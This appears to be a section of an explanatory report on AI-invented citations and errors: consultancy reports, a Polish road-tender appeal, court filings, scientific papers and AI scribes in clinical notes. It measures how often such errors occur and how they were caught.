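Many of the claims in KPMG's report were worse than the citations. It described a Japanese railway company using AI agents to recommend journeys and predict disruptions, but cited a 2019 press release that does not mention AI. A case study of the Dutch telecoms company KPN relied on a page about human agents. Another, about the Austrian electricity supplier Verbund, cited an announcement that Verbund's investment arm was funding a Swedish start-up. GPTZero suspects that someone asked a research tool for examples of companies using AI agents,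 and that the tool reported agents where there were none. That would fit Naser's finding that asking a model for references produces invented ones, but nobody outside KPMG can confirm GPTZero's explanation. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists both the system and the extent of its use as unconfirmed.

GPTZero also judged whether each source it could identify supported KPMG's claim. Combining its two sets of judgments gives the following counts.

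| GPTZero's verdict on the citation | Source supports the claim | Supports it in part | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Doubtful (12) | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Hallucinated (16) | 6 | 4 | 6 |

The accurate citations did no better than the ones GPTZero calls hallucinated. The numbers are small and one firm made all the judgments, but the results suggest that correcting every title and author would have left KPMG with much the same false case studies.

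GPTZero has a commercial interest in these findings, and its article on KPMG ends by inviting readers to try the product. The company claims that its citation checker is more than 99 percent accurate, as Fortune (2026) reported, but concedes a higher rate of false alarms because the software flags anything it cannot verify online. It also defines "hallucinated" broadly. In KPMG's case the word mostly means a corrupted citation, with a paraphrased title or the wrong author. A careless person could produce some of those, though GPTZero argues that a person would not do it so consistently. The findings about KPMG's claims have stronger support, which does not depend on GPTZero's software. The Financial Times verified the errors, and the organisations described in the report disputed the claims, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*.

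A late July 2026 instalment of GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* covers four reports by PwC Middle East, on government services, electric vehicles, the security of car charging and AI agents. International Accounting Bulletin describes them as papers meant to help partners win consulting work in the region. One report promoted a PwC method called Citizen Pulse and said the governments of Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia were using it. For Denmark and Australia, it cited the home pages of government websites, which do not mention the method. For the United States, it cited a software company's press release that mentions neither Citizen Pulse nor the two agencies supposedly using it.

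GPTZero concludes that PwC appears to have hallucinated a product and four government customers. That may go slightly too far, since GPTZero also found signs that PwC Australia ran surveys under the Citizen Pulse name between 2018 and 2023. But those surveys seem unrelated to the system in the report, and they would not explain the government customers in the other three countries.

Only four citations across the PwC reports met GPTZero's definition of a fake. One link still carried a tag showing that it came from ChatGPT. The tag is better evidence of AI use than GPTZero's estimate that one report was 84 percent likely to be entirely AI-generated, but it doesn't show who wrote the text around the link. According to The Decoder, PwC Middle East told the Financial Times that it was "updating a limited number of supporting citations". That reply does not address the claim about the four governments,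 which would lack support even if every citation were correctly formatted.

### Exdrog's road maintenance bid

The best-documented case outside the courts comes from Poland, where an appeal body heard both sides and published its reasons. In December 2024 the roads authority in Kraków invited bids, in 33 lots, to maintain provincial roads in the Małopolska region until 2028. The construction firm Exdrog made the lowest bid for one lot, at 15.5 million zloty (about €3.7 million).

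The authority asked Exdrog to justify its price and state which rates of value-added tax (VAT) it had used. Some bidders had applied 23 percent to the winter work and others a reduced 8 percent. Under Polish procurement law, a wrong rate counts as an error in calculating the price, so the authority has to reject the bid.

Exdrog replied on 30 May 2025 with a 280-page explanation. To defend the lower rate, it quoted two rulings by the tax authorities, dated 11 April 2022 and 21 December 2023, each with a full reference number. Both supposedly allowed an 8 percent rate on an entire package of road maintenance. The roads authority accepted the explanation and chose Exdrog.

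A rival bidder, Mika, searched for the rulings in EUREKA, the free online register where Poland publishes such rulings with names removed. It found 116 rulings from the first date and 146 from the second, but neither of the two that Exdrog had quoted. Mika also noticed that the quoted text made little sense. The supposed 2022 ruling cited an item number in the VAT law that had applied only until 2020, and the 2023 one relied on the classification code for disinfection and pest control. Exdrog had also cited a real judgment of Poland's Supreme Administrative Court, but that case concerned the income tax of a sailor who worked as a navigator on a research ship.

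Mika appealed. Krajowa Izba Odwoławcza (2025), the chamber that hears procurement disputes in Poland, ruled on 17 October that the information was false. Exdrog had disputed this but offered no evidence that the cited rulings were real. It did not deny using AI tools, and argued that no rule forbids them. The chamber agreed but said it made no difference whether a person or a program had made the mistake. Exdrog also argued that the false passages were a tiny part of a very long document. The chamber rejected this argument because the passages concerned the tax rate, and an error in the rate would have obliged the authority to throw out the bid.

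Mika had brought two charges over the invented rulings. The chamber upheld the charge that Exdrog had misled the authority through recklessness or negligence in a way that could significantly affect its decisions, and ordered the authority to exclude the firm. It dismissed the charge of serious professional misconduct that calls a firm's integrity into question, saying this went much too far for what was in all probability carelessness. A bidder can therefore lose a contract over fabricated sources without proof that it meant to deceive.

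Exdrog would have lost anyway, because its explanation gave a labour cost of 28.10 zloty an hour, below the 2025 legal minimum of 30.50, and included no supporting evidence. The chamber ordered the authority to reject the bid as abnormally low on both grounds.

Exdrog's chief executive, Krystian Barczyk, told the newspaper Puls Biznesu that the ruling had not mentioned AI, that the low price was the reason for the rejection, and that his firm exercises due diligence and uses only "permitted assistance", Notes from Poland reports. He also denied knowingly using AI, according to Global Construction Review's *Contractor’s road-job bid thrown out over AI hallucinations*. Barczyk had not yet received the full written reasons when he spoke. They confirm that price was one ground for rejecting the bid, but they also discuss AI at some length and make the invented rulings a separate ground for exclusion.

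Mika eventually won the contract. Lynx Legal, which represented it, wrote in *Success before the National Appeals Chamber in the AI case* (2026) that the key evidence was a certificate from the tax information service confirming that the rulings had never been issued. Polish industry groups have since called for rules on AI in tenders. Barbara Dzieciuchowicz, who heads a road builders' chamber, wants bidders to disclose how they used AI. She also warned that checking the output can take as long as preparing the documents by hand.

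### Who notices, and what they can do

In each of these cases an outsider raised the alarm. A researcher did so in Australia, journalists in Canada, a competitor in Poland, and a seller of detection software for KPMG and PwC. The clients had the documents first. Kraków's roads authority told the chamber that it lacked the competence to settle the tax question and had taken the bidders' explanations as confirming their rates. Mika, with a contract to win, looked the rulings up. (The known cases probably exaggerate how rarely clients notice, because a client who spots a fake reference in a draft can send it back without telling anyone.)

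Both Deloitte reports contain false references under real people's names. The names make the references more convincing to most readers, but they also let a reporter check with the person named. Tomblin Murphy could tell at once that she had not written the paper cited under her name. No one can do the same for a vague citation to a company's web page, which may be why KPMG's report stayed up for about eight months.

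The consequences depended on what the injured party could do, and little on how many references were false. Australia had a contract and got some of its money back. Mika used its right of appeal to take a 15.5 million zloty contract from a firm that had invented two rulings. Readers of the EY, KPMG and PwC reports had paid nothing, so those firms faced mainly reputational pressure. EY and KPMG withdrew their reports, while PwC said it would update citations.

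False claims in a report can keep spreading after it is withdrawn. Trade publications and a large Czech newspaper had already covered KPMG's report, and GPTZero showed ChatGPT and Google's Gemini repeating its claims. Chatbots also repeated false claims from one of the PwC reports. Someone who later asks a model for evidence may get a false claim with a citation to a real KPMG publication.

### Whether the conclusions survive

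Deloitte said that its corrections in Australia "in no way impact or affect the substantive content" of the report, and the department agreed that the recommendations stood. This is possible. Department of Finance records show that Deloitte's task included an in-depth review of the system's code against the law and official policy. If its staff found a fault in the code, the fault exists even if the footnotes are wrong. The defence is weaker for the report's legal reasoning, where a judge's words can be the evidence. Deloitte vouches for the result, but it missed the errors originally, so someone would have to check what else supports the passages that relied on the invented quotation.

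The Canadian report is harder to defend. According to the Independent, Deloitte drew on made-up papers for conclusions about cost-effectiveness. Those conclusions may still be right, but readers have no reason to believe them until Deloitte produces a real study or its own calculation. Deloitte said AI helped with the citations. If staff wrote the conclusions first and then asked a model to find support, the model may have invented papers because no real ones existed.

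The errors in KPMG's case studies are clearer, because the organisations described said the claims about what they do were wrong. EY's report contained a contradiction that new references could not fix. Its summary put the global market for loyalty points at more than US$200 billion, of which 30 to 50 percent went unused, but later pages gave more than US$200 billion as the value of the unused points alone.

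Exdrog's tax rate might have been right for some of the work. The roads authority told the chamber that tax offices disagree about road maintenance, and the chamber left the authority to work out the correct rate. The invented rulings mattered because the rate was in dispute. Two official decisions on nearly identical contracts would have been strong evidence for Exdrog's price, and the authority had no such evidence.

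## How often invented citations occur in courts and scientific papers

The best available count of invented citations in courts is a list of decisions in which a judge noticed a problem. Researchers can measure them better in scientific papers, because they can check millions of references against databases of published work, whether or not anyone has complained.

### The count of court decisions

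Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis at HEC Paris and Sciences Po, started his database in April 2025 after noticing in class how little data there was on hallucinations. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

*AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision if the court or tribunal discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not normally enough, but Charlotin includes some decisions where one side alleged AI use and the court did not confirm it, which he calls a judgment call. Each entry is one decision, so Mata v. Avianca counts once despite its 18 listed errors. Some entries record only a warning.

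| Date | Cases listed | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2025 | 160 | |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | 3.0 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.3 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | 3.4 |

The July figure comes from a French headline that Charlotin's site lists, the December one from Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and the October one from Vaquill, a company that sells legal data.

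The legal publishers Lexis and Westlaw put a warning on decisions that discuss unverifiable citations, which allows a rough check of Charlotin's count. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) counted 889 such decisions on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw in early June, when Charlotin listed 1,058 US cases. The federal counts are close (about 720 for Charlotin, 673 for Lexis and 645 for Westlaw), so he is probably not missing many federal decisions that the publishers carry. The state counts differ much more (about 340 for Charlotin, 216 for Lexis and 152 for Westlaw).

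### Whether the problem is shrinking

Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By late November, he had logged 117 in the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. He told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

Charlotin also offers an automated citation checker, PelAIkan, so his view that technology can fix the problem suits his commercial interest. His view that the problem is limited goes against that interest, because alarm about fake citations would help him promote the checker.

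Others describe a growing burden. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Bloomberg Government in December 2025 that the problem was "metastasizing in size". A federal judge in Laredo, Texas, who had sanctioned a lawyer for a brief that cited only one real case, wrote that her court had "scant resources to spare" for finding fake citations. The Fifth Circuit wrote in February 2026 that the problem "shows no sign of abating".

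These statements all predate the decline in Charlotin's figures. They are also partly compatible with his view, since a few hundred decisions a quarter may be a tiny share of all litigation and still take the judges who write them a lot of time.

The decline itself is uncertain, partly because the database dates a case by the court's decision, which can come months after the filing. Mata's entry, for example, has the date of the sanctions order, almost four months after the brief. A decision from the third quarter of 2026 may therefore concern a document drafted in the spring with an older model.

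Decisions also take time to appear in the database. The four quarterly figures for 2026 total 1,390, so 944 of the 2,334 cases are from earlier years. On 29 December 2025, however, the database held only 712. If the totals are comparable, Charlotin later added more than 200 decisions from 2025 or earlier, raising the count for those years by about a third. Adding 86 more decisions from the third quarter of 2026 would bring its count level with the first quarter's, though the first quarter's may grow too.

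The pace of additions to the database fell from about five a day to 3.4 in the autumn. Because this pace does not depend on when courts decided the cases, the fall makes a real decline more likely. It could also reflect less searching, since Charlotin said in December 2025 that keeping up the database was "starting to feel a bit too much". Late additions could erase the small drop between the first and third quarters. The low fourth-quarter figure is harder to explain that way, but it covers less than eight weeks.

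Nobody knows how many court filings lawyers and litigants write with AI, so the number of cases can't be turned into a rate. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) described the 719 cases then in the database as a tiny fraction of US litigation. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI-assisted drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints examined from Santa Clara County, California, up from almost none in 2022. If AI use grew similarly elsewhere while the number of cases held steady or fell, then errors per AI-assisted filing have fallen, as Charlotin thinks. But the Santa Clara estimate is fragile, because one detector flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 percent of the same complaints, depending on its settings.

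Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) describes a proposal to make courts report AI-related sanctions to a central office. This would give a more complete count of the fake citations that courts punish, but it would not show how many filings are AI-assisted or how many fake citations go undetected.

A fall in the count could also reflect a change in the type of error. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit's observation that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. Texas Lawyer suggested in a November headline that subtler errors may be replacing fake citations. One would expect this shift as tools improve, since a model with a search function can find a real case and still misdescribe it. Such errors are harder to spot, so fewer would reach the database. Charlotin records the type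 of error in each case, so someone could compare the mix by quarter, but only for errors that courts caught.

### Which lawyers get caught

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn analysed 114 US cases from Charlotin's database in which lawyers had filed inaccurate material that AI had produced or was suspected of producing. The decisions date from June 2023 to early October 2025. She looked up each lawyer's firm and the side it represented.

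Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, half were solo practices and another 39.5 percent had between 2 and 25 lawyers. Only two firms had more than 1,000. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56 percent of cases and the defendant in 31 percent. The rest were matters such as bankruptcies and family cases. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, including one whom courts called out four times in 30 days.

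The sample can't establish that small firms are more careless. Small and solo practices dominate the US legal profession, as Pfefferkorn notes, so they would account for many of the cases even if every lawyer were equally likely to file a fake citation. Large firms may also catch more errors before filing. Pfefferkorn points to heavy caseloads and limited support in small offices, which seems a plausible explanation.

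The AI tool was identified in only 34 of the 114 cases. ChatGPT was involved in 18 of those 34 and Westlaw's AI tools in six. ChatGPT's lead probably reflects its popularity more than its error rate.

Pfefferkorn left out 160 cases involving people without lawyers, who were already the majority. They still were in October 2026, when Vaquill counted 885 US entries for people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and there were already 361 for 2026.

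### An audit of 111 million references

The largest audit of scientific papers, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, May 2026), avoids the missing-denominator problem by checking whole reference lists. It examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from PubMed Central, which holds published biomedical articles, and from three archives of preprints (papers that authors post before peer review). arXiv covers mainly physics, mathematics and computer science, bioRxiv covers biology, and SSRN covers the social sciences, law and the humanities.

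The researchers checked only the title of each reference. They searched for it in two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found matches for 95.1 percent of the references. They then used a small language model to remove items that were not academic references and clean up badly extracted titles, which left 1.54 percent unmatched. Finally, they searched Google Scholar for these and accepted a reference if it had a clear match there or if several papers had consistently cited the same title.

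Many of the remaining references are real. Some come from obscure sources, and others have formatting that confused the software. So Zhao and colleagues did not count each unmatched reference as an invention. The unmatched rate had been roughly stable until late 2022, before ChatGPT, and they used that level as a baseline for ordinary errors. Their estimate is the excess over it:

estimated rate of invented references = unmatched rate now − unmatched rate before language models

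The table below shows the results for August 2025, the last month of data. The final column applies each rate to a paper with 50 references.

| Archive | References checked | Excess rate | Estimated invented references that month | Expected number per 50 references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 | 0.195 |
| bioRxiv | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 | 0.105 |
| SSRN | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 | 0.955 |
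| PubMed Central | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 | 0.135 |

A PubMed Central paper with 50 references would contain an average of 50 × 0.0027 = 0.135 invented references, or about one for every seven or eight such papers. If each reference were equally likely to be invented, independently of the others, 12.6 percent of these papers would contain at least one. The true share should be lower because an author who accepts one invented reference probably accepts others.

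Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four archives received 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trend continued from September to December. Almost two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where they checked only a tenth of recent papers and appear to have scaled up the result. SSRN has by far the highest rate of invented references but contributes only 6 percent of the total.

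The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about eighteen months after ChatGPT's release. People were already using chatbots to polish their prose in early 2023, so the researchers suggest the later rise may reflect search and research assistants that generate citations automatically. The rise showed no sign of leveling off by the end of their data.

### Who cites invented papers and who gets the credit

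Zhao and colleagues found that invented references are spread thinly across papers rather than concentrated in a few authors' almost entirely fake ones. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1. The pattern was similar in the other archives, though the share of heavily affected papers rose more on SSRN, by 2 points. A paper with one or two invented references among forty real ones looks normal to a reviewer, and presumably to most of its co-authors.

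Social science and computer science had the highest rates of invented citations. Single authors and small teams had higher rates than large teams, perhaps because fewer people look at the reference list. Before 2023, last-named authors (often the senior ones) whose papers later cited invented work had published 62 percent fewer papers on arXiv and 73 percent fewer on SSRN than last authors on similar papers, but only 27 percent fewer in PubMed Central. By 2025 this gap had largely closed.

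The names on invented references are less likely than usual to belong to real researchers. The real researchers who are named have on average 68.8 percent more publications and 58.3 percent more citations than researchers named on comparable real references, and are somewhat more likely to have male names. This fits the finding that models recall frequently cited work best. Real references in the affected papers also favour prominent researchers. This bias may affect scientific credit more than the invented references do, because the real references are far more numerous.

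### What existing review lets through

arXiv's moderators screen submissions before they appear but do not systematically check references. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 rejected manuscripts and found that the rate of invented references in them had reached 2.2 percent by August 2025, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted manuscripts. Moderation therefore removes some invented references indirectly, probably because the papers have other faults, but an estimated 78.8 percent still got through.

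The researchers also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in PubMed Central. They report that 85.3 percent of the invented references were still there after journal review. The figure excludes papers that journals rejected, so it probably understates how many invented references journals stop overall. The two percentages also come from different archives and can't be multiplied to give a survival rate for the whole process.

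Invented citations were markedly less common in the tenth of biomedical journals with the highest impact and markedly more common in the lowest tenth. Among the middle 80 percent of journals, rates ranged from 0.11 to 0.24 percent with no clear relation to impact.

### Audits of computing conferences

Smaller audits check suspicious references by hand, so they can name the affected papers. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined 17,842 papers published in 2024 and 2025 at the main language-processing conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. Software flagged references that mentioned arXiv or one of these conferences if their titles had no close match in four databases. The researchers then searched for the flagged works themselves, and stopped checking a paper once they had confirmed one fake reference in it.

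At least one confirmed fake reference appeared in 295 papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. The share of papers with a fake rose from 0.28 to 2.59 percent, and reached 3.7 percent at EMNLP, the last of the 2025 conferences. The true figures may be higher because the software did not check references to other journals and conferences. Checking by hand was essential because nine out of ten of the 2,950 papers the software flagged had no confirmed fake. Among papers with a single flagged reference, only about one in eighteen had a fake.

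Ansari studied the 100 invented citations found in 53 papers at NeurIPS 2025, an AI conference. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. GPTZero supplied the data after scanning 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers and checking what its software flagged. The affected papers were about 1.1 percent of those scanned. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* classifies 66 of the citations as complete inventions and 27 as real works with corrupted details. A few should have been obvious, including one that listed its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others" and another that credited John Smith and Jane Doe. Of the affected papers, 92 percent had only one or two invented citations, and the larger audit also found them spread thinly across papers.

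The rates of 1.1 percent at NeurIPS and 3.7 percent at EMNLP come from different search methods and definitions. A company produced one with its proprietary tool, and academics produced the other. The difference therefore does not show that EMNLP authors are less careful.

*The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026) checked the citations in all papers from four high-performance computing conferences in 2021 and 2025. It found no citations of non-existent titles in the 2021 papers. In the 2025 papers it found 38, spread across 13 of 353 papers and all four conferences. Each conference required authors to disclose AI use, but none of the papers disclosed using it for citations.

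### What the rise can prove about AI

The timing and distribution of the errors both point to language models. Zhao and colleagues found more invented references in arXiv subfields where more abstracts showed signs of AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44), and the same relationship held for individual papers. It is hard to think of another cause for such a rise in so many fields at once.

A rise in the rate of unmatched references cannot show that AI invented any particular one. If 0.5 percent of references were unmatched before language models and 0.77 percent are now, the excess is 0.27 points, so about 35 percent of today's unmatched references are probably inventions (0.27 ÷ 0.77). In this example, accusing an author solely because a title is unmatched would be wrong about two times in three.

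A confirmed fake citation does not prove that the author who used it relied on AI. Sakai and colleagues found that Google Scholar listed a non-existent paper on attacking language models, supposedly from ACL 2024, and that two papers cited it. Someone could have copied the entry in good faith. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* traces one of the NeurIPS fakes to the first version of an earlier preprint, whose authors later corrected it. The paper suggests that a model learned the fake from that preprint, though a person could also have copied it. In both cases, a model may have invented the reference originally, but the author's mistake was to cite a paper without opening it.

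The estimate could be too high or too low. Databases take time to add recent publications, which could make the latest references look more suspicious than older ones. Searching Google Scholar should reduce this problem but may not remove it. The method can also miss fakes, because it accepts a title if several papers cite it, and a fake title can pass once enough people have copied it. Matching by title also misses real titles with invented authors and can't detect misattributed citations. Zhao and colleagues consider their figure very likely a lower bound. That seems right for bibliographic errors as a whole, but less certain for wholly invented papers.

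### Audits that reach into 2026

An audit in The Lancet by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues covers papers up to 18 February 2026. The team checked 97.1 million references in PubMed Central and found 4,046 invented ones in 2,810 papers, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had an invented reference. The share rose to one in 458 by 2025 and one in 277 among the 2026 papers, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

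Review articles, which summarise other research and often inform treatment guidelines, had a rate of invented references 57 percent higher than other papers. In one 2025 paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references that the team could check were invented and named real urologists as their authors. The team also found signs of paper mills. Two people were core authors of 11 papers in one surgical journal, and those papers contained 15 invented references in total.

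Topaz's team found a rate of invented references about 27 times lower than Zhao and colleagues did, although both audits used PubMed Central. Zhao's team estimated that 0.27 percent of references were invented in August 2025, which implies roughly 1,400 per 10,000 papers at about 51 references per paper. Topaz's team found 51.3 per 10,000 papers at the end of that year.

Much of the gap probably exists because Topaz's team could check only some references. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that the audit excluded references without a PubMed identifier. A nonexistent paper has no identifier of its own, so a fake entered the audit only if it carried another work's identifier. The team estimated that 91 percent of its detections were correct, but did not estimate how many fakes it missed. Its figures are therefore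 best read as a minimum, and the twelvefold rise is more informative than the level. Some of the gap may also exist because Zhao's excess includes real sources that were not indexed.

Conference audits for 2026 show increases too. At the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, a conference on computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* found 3 invented references in 2025 and 17 in 2026, when they appeared in 2.3 percent of papers. Its strict definition excluded incomplete references if the details given were correct. Badalova and Mayr report that final checks at ACL 2026 found citations to non-existent work in more than 100 accepted papers. Sakai and colleagues found 32 such papers in the main proceedings and companion volume of ACL 2025, though they used a different method.

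| Audit | Papers covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 2.5 million, 2020 to August 2025 | 0.21 to 1.91% of references in August 2025 |
| Topaz and colleagues | 2.5 million, 2023 to February 2026 | 1 in 277 papers in early 2026 |
| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842, 2024 and 2025 | 2.59% of papers in 2025 |
| *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* | 4,841, NeurIPS 2025 | 1.1% of papers |
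| Bienz and colleagues | Four conferences, 2021 and 2025 | None in 2021, 3.7% of papers in 2025 |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | SIGCSE Technical Symposium 2026 | 2.3% of papers |

The rise in invented citations in papers and the apparent fall in court cases may both be real, because the audits of papers reflect work done earlier. Topaz's team estimates that publication takes 100 to 200 days from submission, so most biomedical papers published in early 2026 were submitted in the summer or autumn of 2025. None of these audits can yet show how models released during 2026 have affected reference lists.

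Audits may also miss the kinds of citation errors that newer models make. Bienz and colleagues could not get ChatGPT 5 to invent a paper outright, but its citations consistently contained extra words, wrong authors and invalid identifiers. An audit that matches titles loosely would count many of those citations as correct.

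## Wrong drugs, doses and findings in clinical notes

A clinical note is harder to check than a citation because it describes a private conversation. Usually it can be checked only against a recording, if one still exists, and the memories of the people in the room. Much of the evidence on AI-written notes therefore comes from simulated consultations, where researchers know what the doctor and the patient said.

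A wrong dose can get into a patient's record in two ways. An AI scribe can misreport the dose a doctor stated, which is a recording error, or a clinician can ask a model what dose to give and write down a wrong answer. These errors need separate tests. A test for recording errors compares the note with what the doctor said, so a scribe that accurately records a dangerous dose passes. A test of the model's answer checks whether the dose is right for the patient.

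### How a scribe turns a conversation into a note

*For the record* divides the process into five steps. A microphone captures the consultation, and speech recognition software turns it into a transcript that labels the speakers. A language model then drafts a note from the transcript and sometimes the patient's existing chart. The clinician reviews and approves the draft, and the final text goes into the health record.

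Errors can enter at the first step, when software converts speech to text. Meijer and de Jong (2026), in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, describe a scribe at their Amsterdam heart clinic that turned pantoprazole, a drug for stomach acid, into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for plant care, and nebivolol, a heart drug, into a statement that the patient reported no fun. A doctor who reads those lines will probably notice the errors, but misheard numbers are harder to spot. *For the record* describes a test of ten speech recognition systems on dictated orthodontic records, in which one system changed an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day into at least ten minutes. Some systems also inserted words nobody had spoken. The review adds that software often drops or misreads sounds such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which may be a patient's only answer to a question.

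The software can also attribute a statement to the wrong person. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025) played recordings of four simulated family-practice consultations to six commercial scribes. When a third person joined the conversation, two of the scribes often failed to tell the speakers apart, and their notes attributed that person's statements to the patient. A relative's symptom or medicine could get into the patient's record this way.

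The model can make errors in the draft note even when the transcript is accurate. In Amsterdam, a patient described their history of cancer, and the cardiologist's draft note included the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy". Three of the scribes that Ha and colleagues tested put information under examination findings although there had been no physical examination. The quality of the transcript did not predict the quality of the note. One scribe produced a weaker note from an excellent transcript, and two did the reverse.

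Access to the chart helps an AI system fill in details that nobody says aloud. If a patient mentions a "diuretic", the Amsterdam system can match it to the furosemide 20 mg once daily on the medication list. But a dose taken from the chart will be wrong if the patient has stopped taking the drug or the list is out of date.

### How many errors to expect in one note

The GPT-4 evaluation by Asgari and colleagues is still the most useful source for estimating how many errors a draft contains, because doctors checked every sentence. The team ran sets of 25 mock consultations through 18 configurations of prompt and workflow. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. Hallucinations appeared in 1.47 percent of sentences. Major hallucinations, which could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected, appeared in 0.65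 percent of sentences.

For a note of 40 sentences, these rates give:

expected hallucinated sentences = 40 × 0.0147 = 0.59

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − 0.0147)⁴⁰ ≈ 45%

chance of at least one major one = 1 − (1 − 0.0065)⁴⁰ ≈ 23%

The first figure doesn't depend on how the errors are spread across notes, but the other two are probably too high because hallucinations cluster. A model that invents a diagnosis in one section may well invent a matching test in the plan. If hallucinations always came in pairs within a note, the expected number would still be 0.59, but the chance of finding any would fall to about 25 percent. Fewer patients would have a faulty note, but each faulty note would contain more errors.

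The instructions given to the model also made a large difference. The table shows four of the 18 configurations, each with 25 notes.

| Configuration | Hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured prompt | 9 | 24 | 114 |
| Model extracts a list of facts first, then writes the note | 54 | 47 | 188 |
| Output in fixed fields, first version | 4 | 61 | 130 |
| Output in fixed fields, after three revisions | 3 | 0 | 54 |

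Extracting the facts first produced six times as many hallucinations as the structured prompt, although it seems a sensible precaution. The first fixed-field version had few hallucinations but the most major omissions, so a developer who measured only hallucinations would have thought it was safe. The 45 percent figure is therefore an average over good and bad designs and does not describe any product. It also seems to include one set of notes that clinicians wrote for comparison, and another in which the model had to repair a deliberately bad note.

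Fabrications appeared mainly in the plan, the part of the note with instructions for colleagues and patients. Asgari and colleagues were more worried about negations, which also appeared mostly in the plan. If the plan contradicts the consultation, a later reader cannot tell which version is true.

All the researchers worked for Tortus, which makes an AI scribe, so their conclusion that careful prompting can bring errors below human levels warrants some caution. However, they published their failed configurations along with the good ones.

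### Wrong drugs and strengths

A medication list is a harder test than a general summary because almost every word matters. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, ten Australian pharmacists wore camera glasses and recorded simulated interviews about the medicines a patient was taking. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then filled in a structured form from the video. Across 100 test interviews covering 372 medicines, it got 46 of 2,160 items wrong, with 10 omissions and 36 false entries.

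| Item | False entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Patient details | 11 | Nine wrong dates of birth; an allergy to prawns recorded as no known allergies |
| Drug name | 8 | Five involved products that combine two drugs |
| Strength or form | 8 | 145 mg recorded as 160 mg; an ordinary product recorded as slow-release |
| Dosing directions | 2 | "When required" recorded as one or two tablets at night |
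| Reason for taking the drug | 2 | Pain, which nobody had mentioned |
| Clinical notes | 5 | Wrong length of time on the drug |

Overall accuracy was 98 percent, but some of the errors could hurt a patient. At most 16 of the 372 medicines, or about one in 23, had a false name or strength. Most of these errors look like misread labels or misheard words, and few are pure inventions. The clearest fabrication is the entry for pain.

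The researchers then gave the model only the audio. It got the strength and form right for 28 percent of medicines, because people often show a box to the pharmacist without reading it out. But the model rarely guessed, and 358 of its 410 errors in this test were items it marked as missing. A blank field is much safer than a wrong number because it prompts someone to look at the box. The result also shows that a model can leave a value blank fairly reliably when the form and the prompt allow it, at least in a task this narrow.

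Ha and colleagues found no wrong drug names or numbers in the notes from the six AI scribes they tested, but all six left out relevant information and some lost detail by simplifying. One recorded a Colles fracture, a type of broken wrist, as a "dog fracture".

An official audit in the same province found much worse results. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how Supply Ontario, the provincial purchasing agency, had approved 20 scribes for doctors to buy. Each vendor had processed the same two simulated recordings, and medical evaluators had compared the notes with what was said. Twelve of the 20 systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine invented content, such as a referral for therapy, a blood test or the finding "no masses found". Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental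 health in at least one of the recordings.

These figures count systems with at least one error, so they do not mean that 60 percent of drug names were wrong. With only two recordings, one hard-to-hear name could account for most of the twelve. The recordings Ha's team used may also have been unusually easy, because they come from a public website for exam candidates, and the researchers acknowledge that vendors could have trained their software on them. Neither test can give a reliable error rate for drug names, but together they suggest that the rate depends heavily on the recording.

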